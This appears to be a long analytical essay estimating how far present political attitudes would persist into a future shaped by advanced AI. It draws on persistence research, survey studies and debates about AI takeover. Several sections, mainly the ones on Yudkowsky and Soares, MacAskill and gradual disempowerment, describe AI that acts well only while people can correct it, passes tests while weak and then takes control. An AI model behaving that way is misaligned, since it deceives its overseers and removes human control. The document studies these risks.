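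Hanson doubts the takeover. AI may be immortal, but firms, cities and nations can also outlive any person, and their values often change. Software can last forever too, yet people keep altering it and it decays. He thinks only a sudden, enormous leap in one AI's abilities could plausibly give anyone lasting control of everything, and he is sceptical that one will happen. His examples show that a long life doesn't by itself keep values stable. They are weaker evidence that error correction and periodic resets would fail to do so, because no firm or nation has been able to apply those to its members' minds.

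An invented example shows how competition could erase political starting points. Some groups in each imaginary country put expansion ahead of everything else. They hold 10 per cent of resources in the bitter country, where the parties have been preparing to fight each other, and 1 per cent in the calm one. Everyone else spends more on other things and grows more slowly, so the ratio of the expanders' resources to everyone else's rises by 2 per cent a year. After t years, the ratio is

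starting ratio × 1.02ᵗ.

| Years | Expanders' share, calm country | Expanders' share, bitter country | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 7% | 45% | 38 |
| 250 | 59% | 94% | 35 |
| 400 | 97% | nearly 100% | 3 |

After 400 years, expanders own almost everything in both countries, and the two are almost indistinguishable. But the gap between them first grows, peaking at about 54 points after about 170 years. If something fixed both countries' values then, C would be about 6. Competition can therefore magnify a political difference for a long time before removing it.

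A single dominant power could stop this process, and so could secure defence, once nobody had unclaimed resources left to expand into.

AI might also make all values equally competitive. A fanatic's AI could spend a thousand years accumulating resources and only then pursue his creed, and a humanist's AI could do the same. If both grew equally fast, starting shares of, say, 1 and 10 per cent of resources would last indefinitely. Similarly, Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an owner can keep up with rivals by letting his AI make as much money as possible without supervision, while still owning the money.

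However, the growth rates would have to be almost exactly equal. An advantage of 0.02 per cent a year would have the same effect in about 40,000 years as an advantage of 2 per cent has in 400. Some values also require spending now. People who want to feed the hungry or punish living heretics can't wait a thousand years, so their wealth would grow more slowly than that of people whose goals can wait.

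Hanson also sees a danger in MacAskill's wish to limit competition between countries so that humanity has time to reflect, because a body strong enough to enforce those limits might itself lock in values. Hanson suspects that many people would welcome such a body because they fear their own values would lose in open competition.

### Drift when selection is weak

Hanson has since argued that selection between cultures is now unusually weak. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and that war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones whose customs served them badly. These cultures then merged into a few hundred national ones, and later into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, while activists keep changing norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.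 Hanson therefore expects norms to drift, with nothing to correct them quickly.

The main remaining pressure comes from differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect. Hanson notes that small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 2 million would pass 8 billion after twelve doublings, or 240 years. He expects the groups that come to dominate to grow rich and peaceful in turn, and then to drift as well.

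If he is right, today's party hatreds could vanish within a few centuries. But some present values would do well for a time, since the winners would descend from groups that already exist. The projection also assumes that the children stay in the group through twelve doublings, and that nothing fixes values in the meantime. Hanson thinks human-level AI would add to the selection of cultures only if AI systems were free to develop cultures independently of human ones. If transformative AI arrives within a few decades and its owners keep it under control, neither drift nor birth rates will have had time to change values much.

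### AI with goals nobody chose

Yudkowsky once proposed that AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more. He now argues, with Nate Soares, that AI built with present methods would not do this. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the central claim of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

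Yudkowsky and Soares note that developers make a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, not by writing in its goals line by line. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. An AI that cares about people and one that cares only about getting approval might act identically while people can correct them. If both became far more powerful than humanity, only the first would still have a reason to treat people well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences that come out of training to be complicated, practically impossible to predict and almost certainly different from ours.

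Supporters of this view often compare training an AI to evolution. Evolution favoured people who had many children, but it gave them a desire for sex, and they later invented contraception. Critics reply that training is more like breeding dogs. Breeders can choose which traits to encourage and can check the results, which evolution could not do. This makes success more likely, though breeders have never had to produce an animal much cleverer than themselves.

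If an AI with such goals took over, the two imaginary countries would probably end up with equally alien values. The AI might retain traces of politics from the human writing in its training data, but nobody would have chosen to preserve them. Political culture could still affect whether the takeover happened. Suppose its probability were 10 per cent in the calm country and 20 per cent in the bitter one. If a surviving future has a value of 1, bitterness would lower the expected value of the future from 0.9 to 0.8, even if later reflection removed every trace of party hatred and R were zero.

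Political bitterness might raise or lower the risk. Parties that refuse to work together might fail to pass safety laws, and leaders who fear their rivals might rush to build AI first. But a deadlocked legislature might refuse AI companies the money or permits they need, which would give researchers more time.

MacAskill takes the risk of AI takeover seriously but rejects the claim that it is nearly certain. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk high but not extremely high, giving 1 to 40 per cent as an example. His own range is 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* takes a similar position. It praises the book's explanation of the basic danger but not its conclusion, because the book leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered.

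Defenders of the book say that current safety research is insufficient, not that it is useless. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient. Researchers may have help from AI about as capable as people, and they may gain time by restraining untrustworthy systems or making deals with them. He is optimistic partly because he thinks very large jumps in progress are unlikely, and slower progress would give people more chances to notice and correct faults. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at today's rate, although he gives a 10 to 20 per cent probability to much larger jumps.

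Another commenter in that discussion doubted that developers can test AI in the environments that matter. An AI too weak to take over might pass every test, but the results would be weak evidence of what it would do once it was strong enough. This is the main difficulty for MacAskill's position, and tests on weaker systems can't fully resolve it. On his figures, misaligned AI reduces L by at most a tenth, while on Yudkowsky and Soares's view it reduces L almost to zero unless people stop building towards superintelligence.

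### Institutions that no longer need people

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought, much as governments in Hadshar's account need their workers' taxes. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI did nearly all the work, people's wages would dwindle, and so would their influence as buyers.

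Competition would drive the change. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Each AI system could do exactly what its company or ministry asked while the whole economy moved away from what people wanted.

Attempts to fix one system could weaken another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

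Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. AI could remove this safeguard by spreading an ideology without living human followers. Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile chatbot character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing in 2023, is a small example of a pattern that spread partly through machines. It became famous when users posted their conversations with it. Those posts became training data for later models, and a model from a different company would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect AI to find more polarizing political stories faster than societies can learn to resist them.

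Politics could therefore become more bitter as it became less important. In the second imaginary country, the parties might fight over elections for decades while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers and decided how to carry out policy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but their share of influence shrinks, and a worse one, in which they can no longer obtain necessities such as land and energy.

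Neither outcome has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Elections and parliaments could continue after both are lost.

### Whether people would let it happen

Davidson finds much of this unconvincing unless AI is misaligned or a few people end up with the power. He points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that some people will still own capital when wages disappear, and that trustworthy AI could invest it for them. Owners would also remain the main customers for films, news and ideas, so they could refuse to pay for a culture that harmed them.

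He sees even less reason to expect presidents and the heads of AI companies to lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, they could ask truthful AI systems what was about to happen, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guesses that a future in which AI is technically aligned but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If he is right, gradual change would mostly lead to rule by a small group whose members' values would still matter.

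But owning something or holding an office doesn't always bring control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer sets the rates or decides how to spend the money. The comparison is limited, because kings lost those powers through open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne. That history suggests people would notice a transfer of power and fight over it.

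Jedlička's main objection, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts like Kulveit's include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political organization and refusal. He borrows a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. He doesn't expect this resistance to bring a calm correction, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology itself does.

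This gives political culture a larger role than Kulveit's account suggests. People in the calm country might agree on which decisions to keep in human hands. In the bitter country, the parties might each treat the same proposal as the other side's trick, or compete to use AI against each other. But fierce partisans are also good at organizing, and an angry movement could block changes that contented voters would accept.

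Davidson argues that much of the work can wait because a slow danger leaves time to respond. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, gives a reason to doubt this. People notice when they lose a job, but a change in culture alters what they want, so they may never feel they have lost anything. *Position* (2026) also recommends acting early, by taxing tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) before governments lose their reason to serve citizens. Like Hadshar, the paper cites oil states, but it wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries better illustrate the milder outcome, in which citizens are fairly comfortable but have little say.

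The only estimate of timing comes from an earlier workshop paper, Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026). In its simulation, people's ability to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard protections. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and can't be checked, because nobody has data on post-AGI governments.

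The same paper raises a possibility that conflicts with the rest of this view. Officials might write the values of 2026 into governing systems, and by 2050 perhaps nobody would have the skill or authority to change them. Today's politics could then survive in the rules even though human influence was gone.

### What would be left of today's politics

Under competition, the effect of today's political culture fades over about 400 years in the example, or 40,000 if the growth advantage is a hundred times smaller. If there is no advantage, the effect doesn't fade. Politics can change the odds of a takeover by misaligned AI, but it can't predictably change the AI's goals. If humans completely and permanently lose influence, none of today's political values will remain unless somebody has already built them into the machinery. On Sahoo's weakly supported figures, that loss could take 15 to 35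 years.

These outcomes limit L even if none of them is certain. Someone who gives misaligned takeover a probability of 10 per cent, gradual loss of influence 10 per cent, and endless competition 30 per cent can put L no higher than 0.5, which is below the 0.6 used in the high illustration at the start.

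## How long political values last

If people do keep control of advanced AI, C depends partly on whether today's political attitudes last until they choose the values to lock in. Nobody knows when that will be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When the question was instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, so the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on wording. AI has improved quickly since 2023, and the same researchers might well give earlier dates now.

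Someone who will be 50 in 2047 is 29 today. If the people making the decisions then are about as old as today's presidents and company heads, nearly all of them are already adults, and the influence of today's politics depends on whether they keep their current attitudes. By 2116, most people of that age would be the children or grandchildren of today's adults. For today's politics to influence them, political attitudes would also have to pass from one generation to the next.

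### How far adults change their minds

A person who answers the same survey question differently two years later may have changed her mind, or she may have misread the question or been in an unusual mood. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) found a way to tell lasting change from temporary variation, using the General Social Survey, which interviewed several groups of American adults three times each over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If people really change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, whereas if their answers only vary around a fixed attitude, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

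Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted the third answer as

a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer],

where a is a constant and b measures how predictable people are. A φ of 0.5 means that all the changes are temporary, and a φ near 1 means that they last. Across 183 questions about politics, race, gender, free speech and habits such as churchgoing, most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the questions, there was no sign of lasting change at all.

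One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been noise, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, or less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed evidence of having changed their minds for good.

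The rate of lasting change was below 1 per cent for most questions and never above 5 per cent, but even low rates can add up. If 1 per cent of people made a lasting change every two years, regardless of whether they had changed before, about 10 per cent would have changed at least once after twenty years. At a rate of 5 per cent, about 40 per cent would have.

Some of the most stable survey answers concern political culture. Answers to more than half of the questions about the civil liberties of atheists, communists, racists and other unpopular groups showed no lasting change. Most people seem to decide before they turn 18 how much freedom such groups deserve. People under 30 sometimes made lasting changes in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves, but Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of such changes after that age.

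Feelings about the other party may be less stable. The strongest evidence of lasting change was for the question about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch. Nearly all of that evidence came from the group interviewed between 2008 and 2012, when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. Respondents may have applied the same standards to a different president. Dislike of a party could similarly change if the party got new leaders, even if the people who disliked it were as intolerant as before.

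The method can miss lasting change. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the change appears in the constant a and not in φ. Careless answers also make lasting change look temporary. Four years is also a short period, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer-running surveys that people's attitudes do change after major events in their lives. Its own model, which draws on six such surveys, allows for both a strong early influence and later change. Gaining control of advanced AI would be a bigger event than any in these surveys, so a decider's values could be less settled than those of an ordinary person of the same age.

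### Children taught under the Nazis

Germany is a harder test of whether early attitudes last, because many people educated under the Nazi government lived for another half-century after it was replaced. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Respondents counted as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, one of which was whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

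About 4 per cent of the whole sample met this standard, but about 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s did, more than double the share among those born in the decade before or after. After adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth found that the share in the 1930s group was 5.8 percentage points higher than among everyone else, whose share was 3.6 per cent. Some of this gap exists because antisemitism is generally lower among people born later, but the 1930s group was still 3.9 points above others born before 1950.

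These people were between 6 and 15 when the regime fell, and they then lived for 50 or 60 years under governments that rejected Nazi racial doctrine. People born in the 1920s also had more hostile attitudes on average, but the men among them were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. They found that fewer men of that age had survived in places with more antisemitic activity, which supports this explanation.

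The Nazis put far more effort into indoctrination than an ordinary polarized country does. Racial ideology took up 45 of the 105 pages in the official handbook for training the Hitler Youth. Even so, about nine in ten Germans born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when surveyed. The effect on average attitudes was modest, at 0.35 points on the seven-point scale.

People born in the 1940s were less than half as likely as the 1930s group to be committed antisemites, even though many of their parents had been adults under Nazism. This matters if lock-in happens late, because although the political hatred taught to children lasted for the rest of their lives, much of it apparently did not pass to people who grew up after the teaching stopped.

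### From one generation to the next

Older local prejudices seem to have made the teaching more effective. Anti-Jewish parties competed in German elections from the 1890s, and Voigtländer and Voth compared towns by how well these parties did before 1914. In the third of places with the most support, nearly 8 per cent of people in the recent surveys were committed antisemites, compared with a little over 2 per cent in the third with the least. Voigtländer and Voth's *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012) had reported a similar link between local votes from 1890 to 1933 and present attitudes, with some evidence that parents pass these attitudes to their children.

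The same two economists, Voigtländer and Voth, traced the pattern back to the Black Death in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). When the plague reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, and residents of some towns murdered their Jewish neighbors. Voigtländer and Voth compared 325 places with clear records of Jewish settlement and of what happened during the plague. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in towns with a plague-era massacre as in towns without one. The Nazi party's share of the vote in 1928 was also 1.5 times as large there, and the inhabitants later wrote more letters to a virulently antisemitic newspaper.

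Many of these towns had hardly any Jewish residents for centuries in between. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that families, churches and local customs passed the hostility down. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf, for instance, celebrated a fourteenth-century attack on its Jews every year until 1968. Most of the towns were small, and few outsiders moved in. The link was weaker in towns with a strong tradition of long-distance trade and in those that grew quickly after 1750.

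Migration also seems to have weakened a more recent political legacy, that of the Nazi vote in Germany. In *Persistence and Activation of Right-Wing Political Ideology*, Cantoni, Hagemeister and Westcott (2019) compared the Nazi vote of 1933 with support for the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party founded in 2013 to oppose bailouts during the euro crisis. In its first national election, the AfD did about equally well whether or not a place had favoured the Nazis. By 2017 the party had turned to nationalism and opposition to immigration, and it did better in places with a strong Nazi vote in 1933. The connection was much weaker where many ethnic Germans expelled from eastern Europe had settled after the war. According to The Economist's *Nationalism's deep roots*, in places with few such newcomers and average support for the far right, an extra 1 per cent for the Nazis in 1933 went with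 an extra gain of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for the AfD between 2013 and 2017.

In surveys from 1996 to 2016, people in the former Nazi strongholds already held more right-wing attitudes, and they did not shift further right between 2014 and 2016. Cantoni and his co-authors conclude that the attitudes had been there all along and that a respectable-looking party gave people a way to act on them. They call this "activation". If they are right, a long period of calm in the second imaginary country would not prove that its hatreds were gone.

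The effect is small, though. Across all municipalities, a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically vary) in the Nazi vote went with a difference of 0.08 standard deviations in the AfD vote. On its own, a relationship of that strength would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the AfD vote between places. Old local differences also cannot explain the party's national growth. It won 4.7 per cent of the vote in 2013 and, according to *What Nationalism is Doing to Germany (Again)*, 20.8 per cent in 2025.

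### Whether the maps can be trusted

The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that many apparent links between the distant past and the present could be geographic coincidences. Neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other, so a map of almost anything has large patches of high and low values. Some patches on a map of medieval violence will probably overlap with patches on a map of modern votes, even if the two are unrelated. Standard statistical tests treat each town as separate evidence, so they may count one chance overlap as dozens of confirmations.

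Kelly (2019) tested how much this matters in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* by scattering 200 imaginary towns over a square and generating pairs of unrelated patterns across them. For each pair he calculated a t-statistic, which measures the size of an apparent effect relative to its uncertainty. Researchers often take a value above 2 as evidence of a real effect, because chance should produce one only about 5 per cent of the time. When towns resembled each other over distances up to three-tenths of the square's width, nearly half of the unrelated pairs passed this test. Keeping false alarms at 5 per cent would have required a cut-off of 5.5. When he used the actual locations of German towns between the wars, with resemblance over about 300 kilometres, almost a quarter of the unrelated pairs scored above 5.

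Kelly re-examined 27 published studies and found that only about a quarter of the results held up. Kelly's later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, added simple checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half. The most demanding test so far, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), removed broad trends and divided the places into a few large groups, so that near neighbours no longer counted as independent evidence. Of 30 results, only two remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent.

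These tests do not show that the past has no influence. Conley and Kelly warn that the data may be too weak to tell a large effect from none, and note that they checked only one leading result per study. They mention the work on medieval pogroms as a prominent example of this literature but say they are not trying to disprove any individual study.

In defence of the pogrom research, the medieval massacres predict several kinds of later antisemitism, even after adjusting for economic and geographical differences. But the maps of Nazi votes, letters and deportations probably resemble each other, so if the medieval map matches the first by accident, it may well match the others too. The result about expelled Germans is somewhat harder to dismiss, because the link weakened where many new families arrived, as it should if hostility passes down through families. Still, *Long-Term Effects of Oppression*,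 a study of political Catholicism and the AfD, calls the way attitudes reach later generations an important difficulty for all such research.

Kelly's objection is much weaker against the findings on Nazi schooling, because they compare people born in different decades rather than people living in different places. The evidence that attitudes learned in childhood can last a lifetime is therefore much stronger than the evidence that attitudes last for centuries.

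### Attitudes that changed quickly

Some attitudes have changed within a few decades. In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey recount that thirty years later this opinion had become so rare that the General Social Survey stopped asking about it. Support for same-sex marriage rose even faster, from 27 per cent of Americans in 1996 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s, according to Gallup's polls.

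Majority opinion can change because younger people with different views replace older people who die, or because living adults change their minds. Kiley and Vaisey think this replacement explains most of the recent growth in support for legal marijuana, since few individuals made lasting changes on that question. But they found lasting changes in individuals' answers to all six of their questions on gay rights. That issue was constantly in the news, and leaders of one party, followed by some in the other, had publicly changed position. Adults can evidently revise settled opinions when the people they follow do so.

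However, both imaginary countries could become more tolerant while remaining 20 points apart on the score for how harshly their values treat opponents. C measures the difference between the countries, so rapid change in national opinion is weaker evidence against carry-over than it first appears.

East and West Germans lived under opposed political systems for four decades before reunification. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared their views in 1997 and 2002 on the state's responsibility for people's financial security, for example in sickness or old age. Easterners wanted the state to do more, but the gap was narrowing. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years, to close. This estimate was projected from five years of change and concerned policy more than feelings about opponents.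 The easterners had also joined a richer country and adopted its institutions, while the two imaginary countries might have little to do with each other.

Dislike between parties can also fall. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured it in 12 wealthy countries over about four decades. It rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in the other six. A country with bitter politics may therefore become calmer within a generation, even without AI. These national averages do not show whether individuals became less hostile or a calmer generation replaced a more hostile one.

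### What different rates of fading would mean

An illustration shows how much the date of lock-in matters. Suppose that a political difference keeps 80 per cent of its size each decade. After t years, the share left is

0.8^(t/10).

The table compares this invented rate with a slower and a faster one.

| Share kept each decade | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
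| 95% | 97% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 89% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 71% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

At the middle rate, the 20-point difference between the two imaginary countries would still be almost 18 points after five years and about 13 after twenty, but only about 2 after a century. If the deciders resembled the public, which they may not, C would be 0.64 for a lock-in in twenty years and 0.11 for one in a hundred. For a lock-in in five years, C would be above 0.7 even at the fastest rate, so how quickly politics fades matters little if lock-in comes very soon. For a lock-in in a hundred years, the slowest and fastest rates give values of C that differ by a factor of about 600.

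No single rate of fading fits all the German studies. If a gap kept 80 per cent of its size each decade, 41 per cent of it would remain after forty years, which is more than the projection for East and West Germany implies. At that rate, only about one part in 650,000 would remain after the roughly 600 years between the plague and the Nazis. A gap would have to keep almost 99 per cent of its size each decade for even half of it to last that long.

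Either the link with medieval violence is largely an accident of geography, or some attitudes hardly fade. Part of a difference could also fade while the rest lasts. Suppose that nine-tenths of a difference halves each decade and the other tenth never fades. Then 32 per cent of the difference would remain after twenty years and about 10 per cent after a hundred. A researcher who watched only the first twenty years could easily conclude that the whole difference would eventually disappear.

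### Why past rates may be a poor guide

All these rates come from periods in which people could expect their children to grow up, find work and live in a recognizable world. Transformative AI could change that within a few years. The upheaval might make political attitudes fade faster, or revive ones that seemed to have disappeared.

Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, use a simple model to explain why unstable conditions could weaken tradition. Each generation can live in one of two ways, and only one of them suits present conditions. Traditionalists copy somebody from the previous generation at no cost. Everyone else pays to find out which way is right. Let s be the probability that a shock between generations makes the old way no better than a guess, and let k be the cost of finding out as a fraction of the gain from choosing correctly. People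 who do better have more children, so the population settles where both types do equally well. Setting their payoffs equal gives the share of traditionalists:

(k − s) / (k × (1 − s)).

If s is as large as k or larger, there are no traditionalists left.

For example, if k is 0.5 and the chance of a shock in each generation is 10 per cent, 89 per cent of people follow tradition. The share falls to 57 per cent when the chance of a shock is 30 per cent, and to zero when it is 50 per cent. Making information easier to get has a similar effect. If AI advice cut k to 0.2 while the chance of a shock stayed at 10 per cent, the share would fall from 89 to 56 per cent. But better information can weaken a custom only if people follow it because they think it works, and it would not change Clara's wish to punish her opponents.

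To test the idea, Giuliano and Nunn estimated how much the climate had varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors had lived with more variation said that tradition mattered less to them. Among families in the same American city, the children of immigrants from such places were less likely to marry within their group or speak its language at home. A replication by Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, has put the results for individuals in some doubt. They compared the published descriptions with the computer code and found several major inconsistencies, and a published correction had not fixed all of them. When they made the code match the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became less clear-cut.

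Even if the theory is right, it describes how cultures adapt over many generations of instability, and AI may allow only a decade. But cultures can also change suddenly. Giuliano and Nunn mention Peri, a village on the island of Manus, and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, both of which gave up their traditional practices for European ones within a generation. In the seventeenth century, upheaval led the Puritans who settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, to abandon many of their traditional values for worse ones, and they took up privateering and large-scale slavery.

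Suppose AI made attitudes change as much in one decade as they otherwise would in three. At the middle rate in the table, a political difference would then keep 51 per cent of its size over ten years instead of 80 per cent, and 26 per cent over twenty years instead of 64. But attitudes may not change faster just because technology does. If they change mainly because older people die and younger ones replace them, faster technological progress would have little effect on the rate, and longer lives would slow it.

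Crises can also revive old hatreds. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the plague and Germany's defeat in 1918 each lowered the threshold for violence against Jews across the country, and that people then acted on hostility that varied from town to town. If AI caused mass unemployment or a sudden loss of national power, people in the second imaginary country could likewise act on whatever hostility remained there. A survey taken in the quiet years before such a shock would underestimate how much of that hostility the deciders might bring with them.

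## Who would hold control and how far they resemble the public

How long ordinary people keep their attitudes matters less if ordinary people do not control advanced AI. If lock-in came within a few years, the people in control would probably include some current leaders of AI companies and governments, whose politics researchers can already compare with the public's.

### Who makes the decisions at the end of 2026

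On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's preferred term for AI). The signatories are a rough guide to who controls the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems in the United States. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. The list soon went out of date, as Huang had resigned by 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

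Under the accord, each company is supposed to have controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to supervise the rest. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so an executive who ignored it would break a public promise but not the law. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and the companies will develop standards among themselves.

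The federal government has stronger means of control. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards. It also decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad. Some states have passed their own AI laws, but *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 to stop them from doing so. Congress and the courts can limit what a president does, and voters can change Congress. Trump's party lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections.

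In China, the state makes the final decisions about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as state-led development with centralized political control. That gives President Xi Jinping and other Communist Party leaders more formal authority over Chinese AI companies than an American president has over American ones.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they also promised a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

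Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the vaguer Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That account doesn't mention the military, and neither account specifies which humans should have control.

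No single person could lock in the world's values today. A few company heads, two presidents and the officials around them make the largest decisions, and most of them can obstruct some of the others. But this arrangement might not last until values are locked in, since AI could help a small group seize power or let a few people accumulate it gradually.

### The politics of founders and researchers

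The most detailed evidence on technology leaders' politics predates the rise of today's AI companies. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives in the last week of February 2017. They contacted 4,245 people drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 691 who replied, they excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States.

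About 75 per cent of these entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9 per cent Trump, while the public had split almost evenly. On taxes and welfare they resembled Democratic voters: 83 per cent wanted higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82 per cent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But on regulation they were closest to Republican donors. Eighty-two per cent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 33 per cent of Democratic voters and 18 per cent of Democratic donors.

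No other group in the study combined opinions in this way. Broockman and colleagues argue that the technology industry attracts people who already think like this, as well as people who profit from light regulation. They found many of the same views among Stanford computer science students, but not among biology students. If they are right, a survey of the general public would be a poor guide to what the industry's leaders want.

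The survey is nearly a decade old, and typical respondents ran companies of about 100 people, far smaller than today's leading AI companies. It also measured opinions about policy rather than hostility to opponents, so a founder with an unusual mix of opinions could still despise the other party as much as any voter does.

In a newer survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned 582 people who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults in May 2024. Both groups placed themselves on a political scale from 0 to 10, where low numbers presumably mean left, as they usually do on such scales. The comparison below adds up the published percentages.

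| Position on the scale | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 70% | 44% |
| 5 | 14% | 18% |
| 6 to 10 | 16% | 37% |
| Either end point (0 or 10) | 6% | 18% |

The researchers leaned further to one side, but far fewer of them chose an extreme position. The last row is only weak evidence that AI companies have few fanatics, because people can be fanatics without placing themselves at the end of a left–right scale. The comparison is also uneven, since fewer than half of the researchers lived in North America, 78 per cent worked at universities, and many were doctoral students with no say over what companies do.

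Researchers and the public also differed over AI systems that might have subjective experience, meaning that they could feel or perceive. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to pass rules on such systems immediately, but only 41 per cent of the researchers did. Forty-one per cent of the public agreed that developers should never build them, compared with 17 per cent of researchers.

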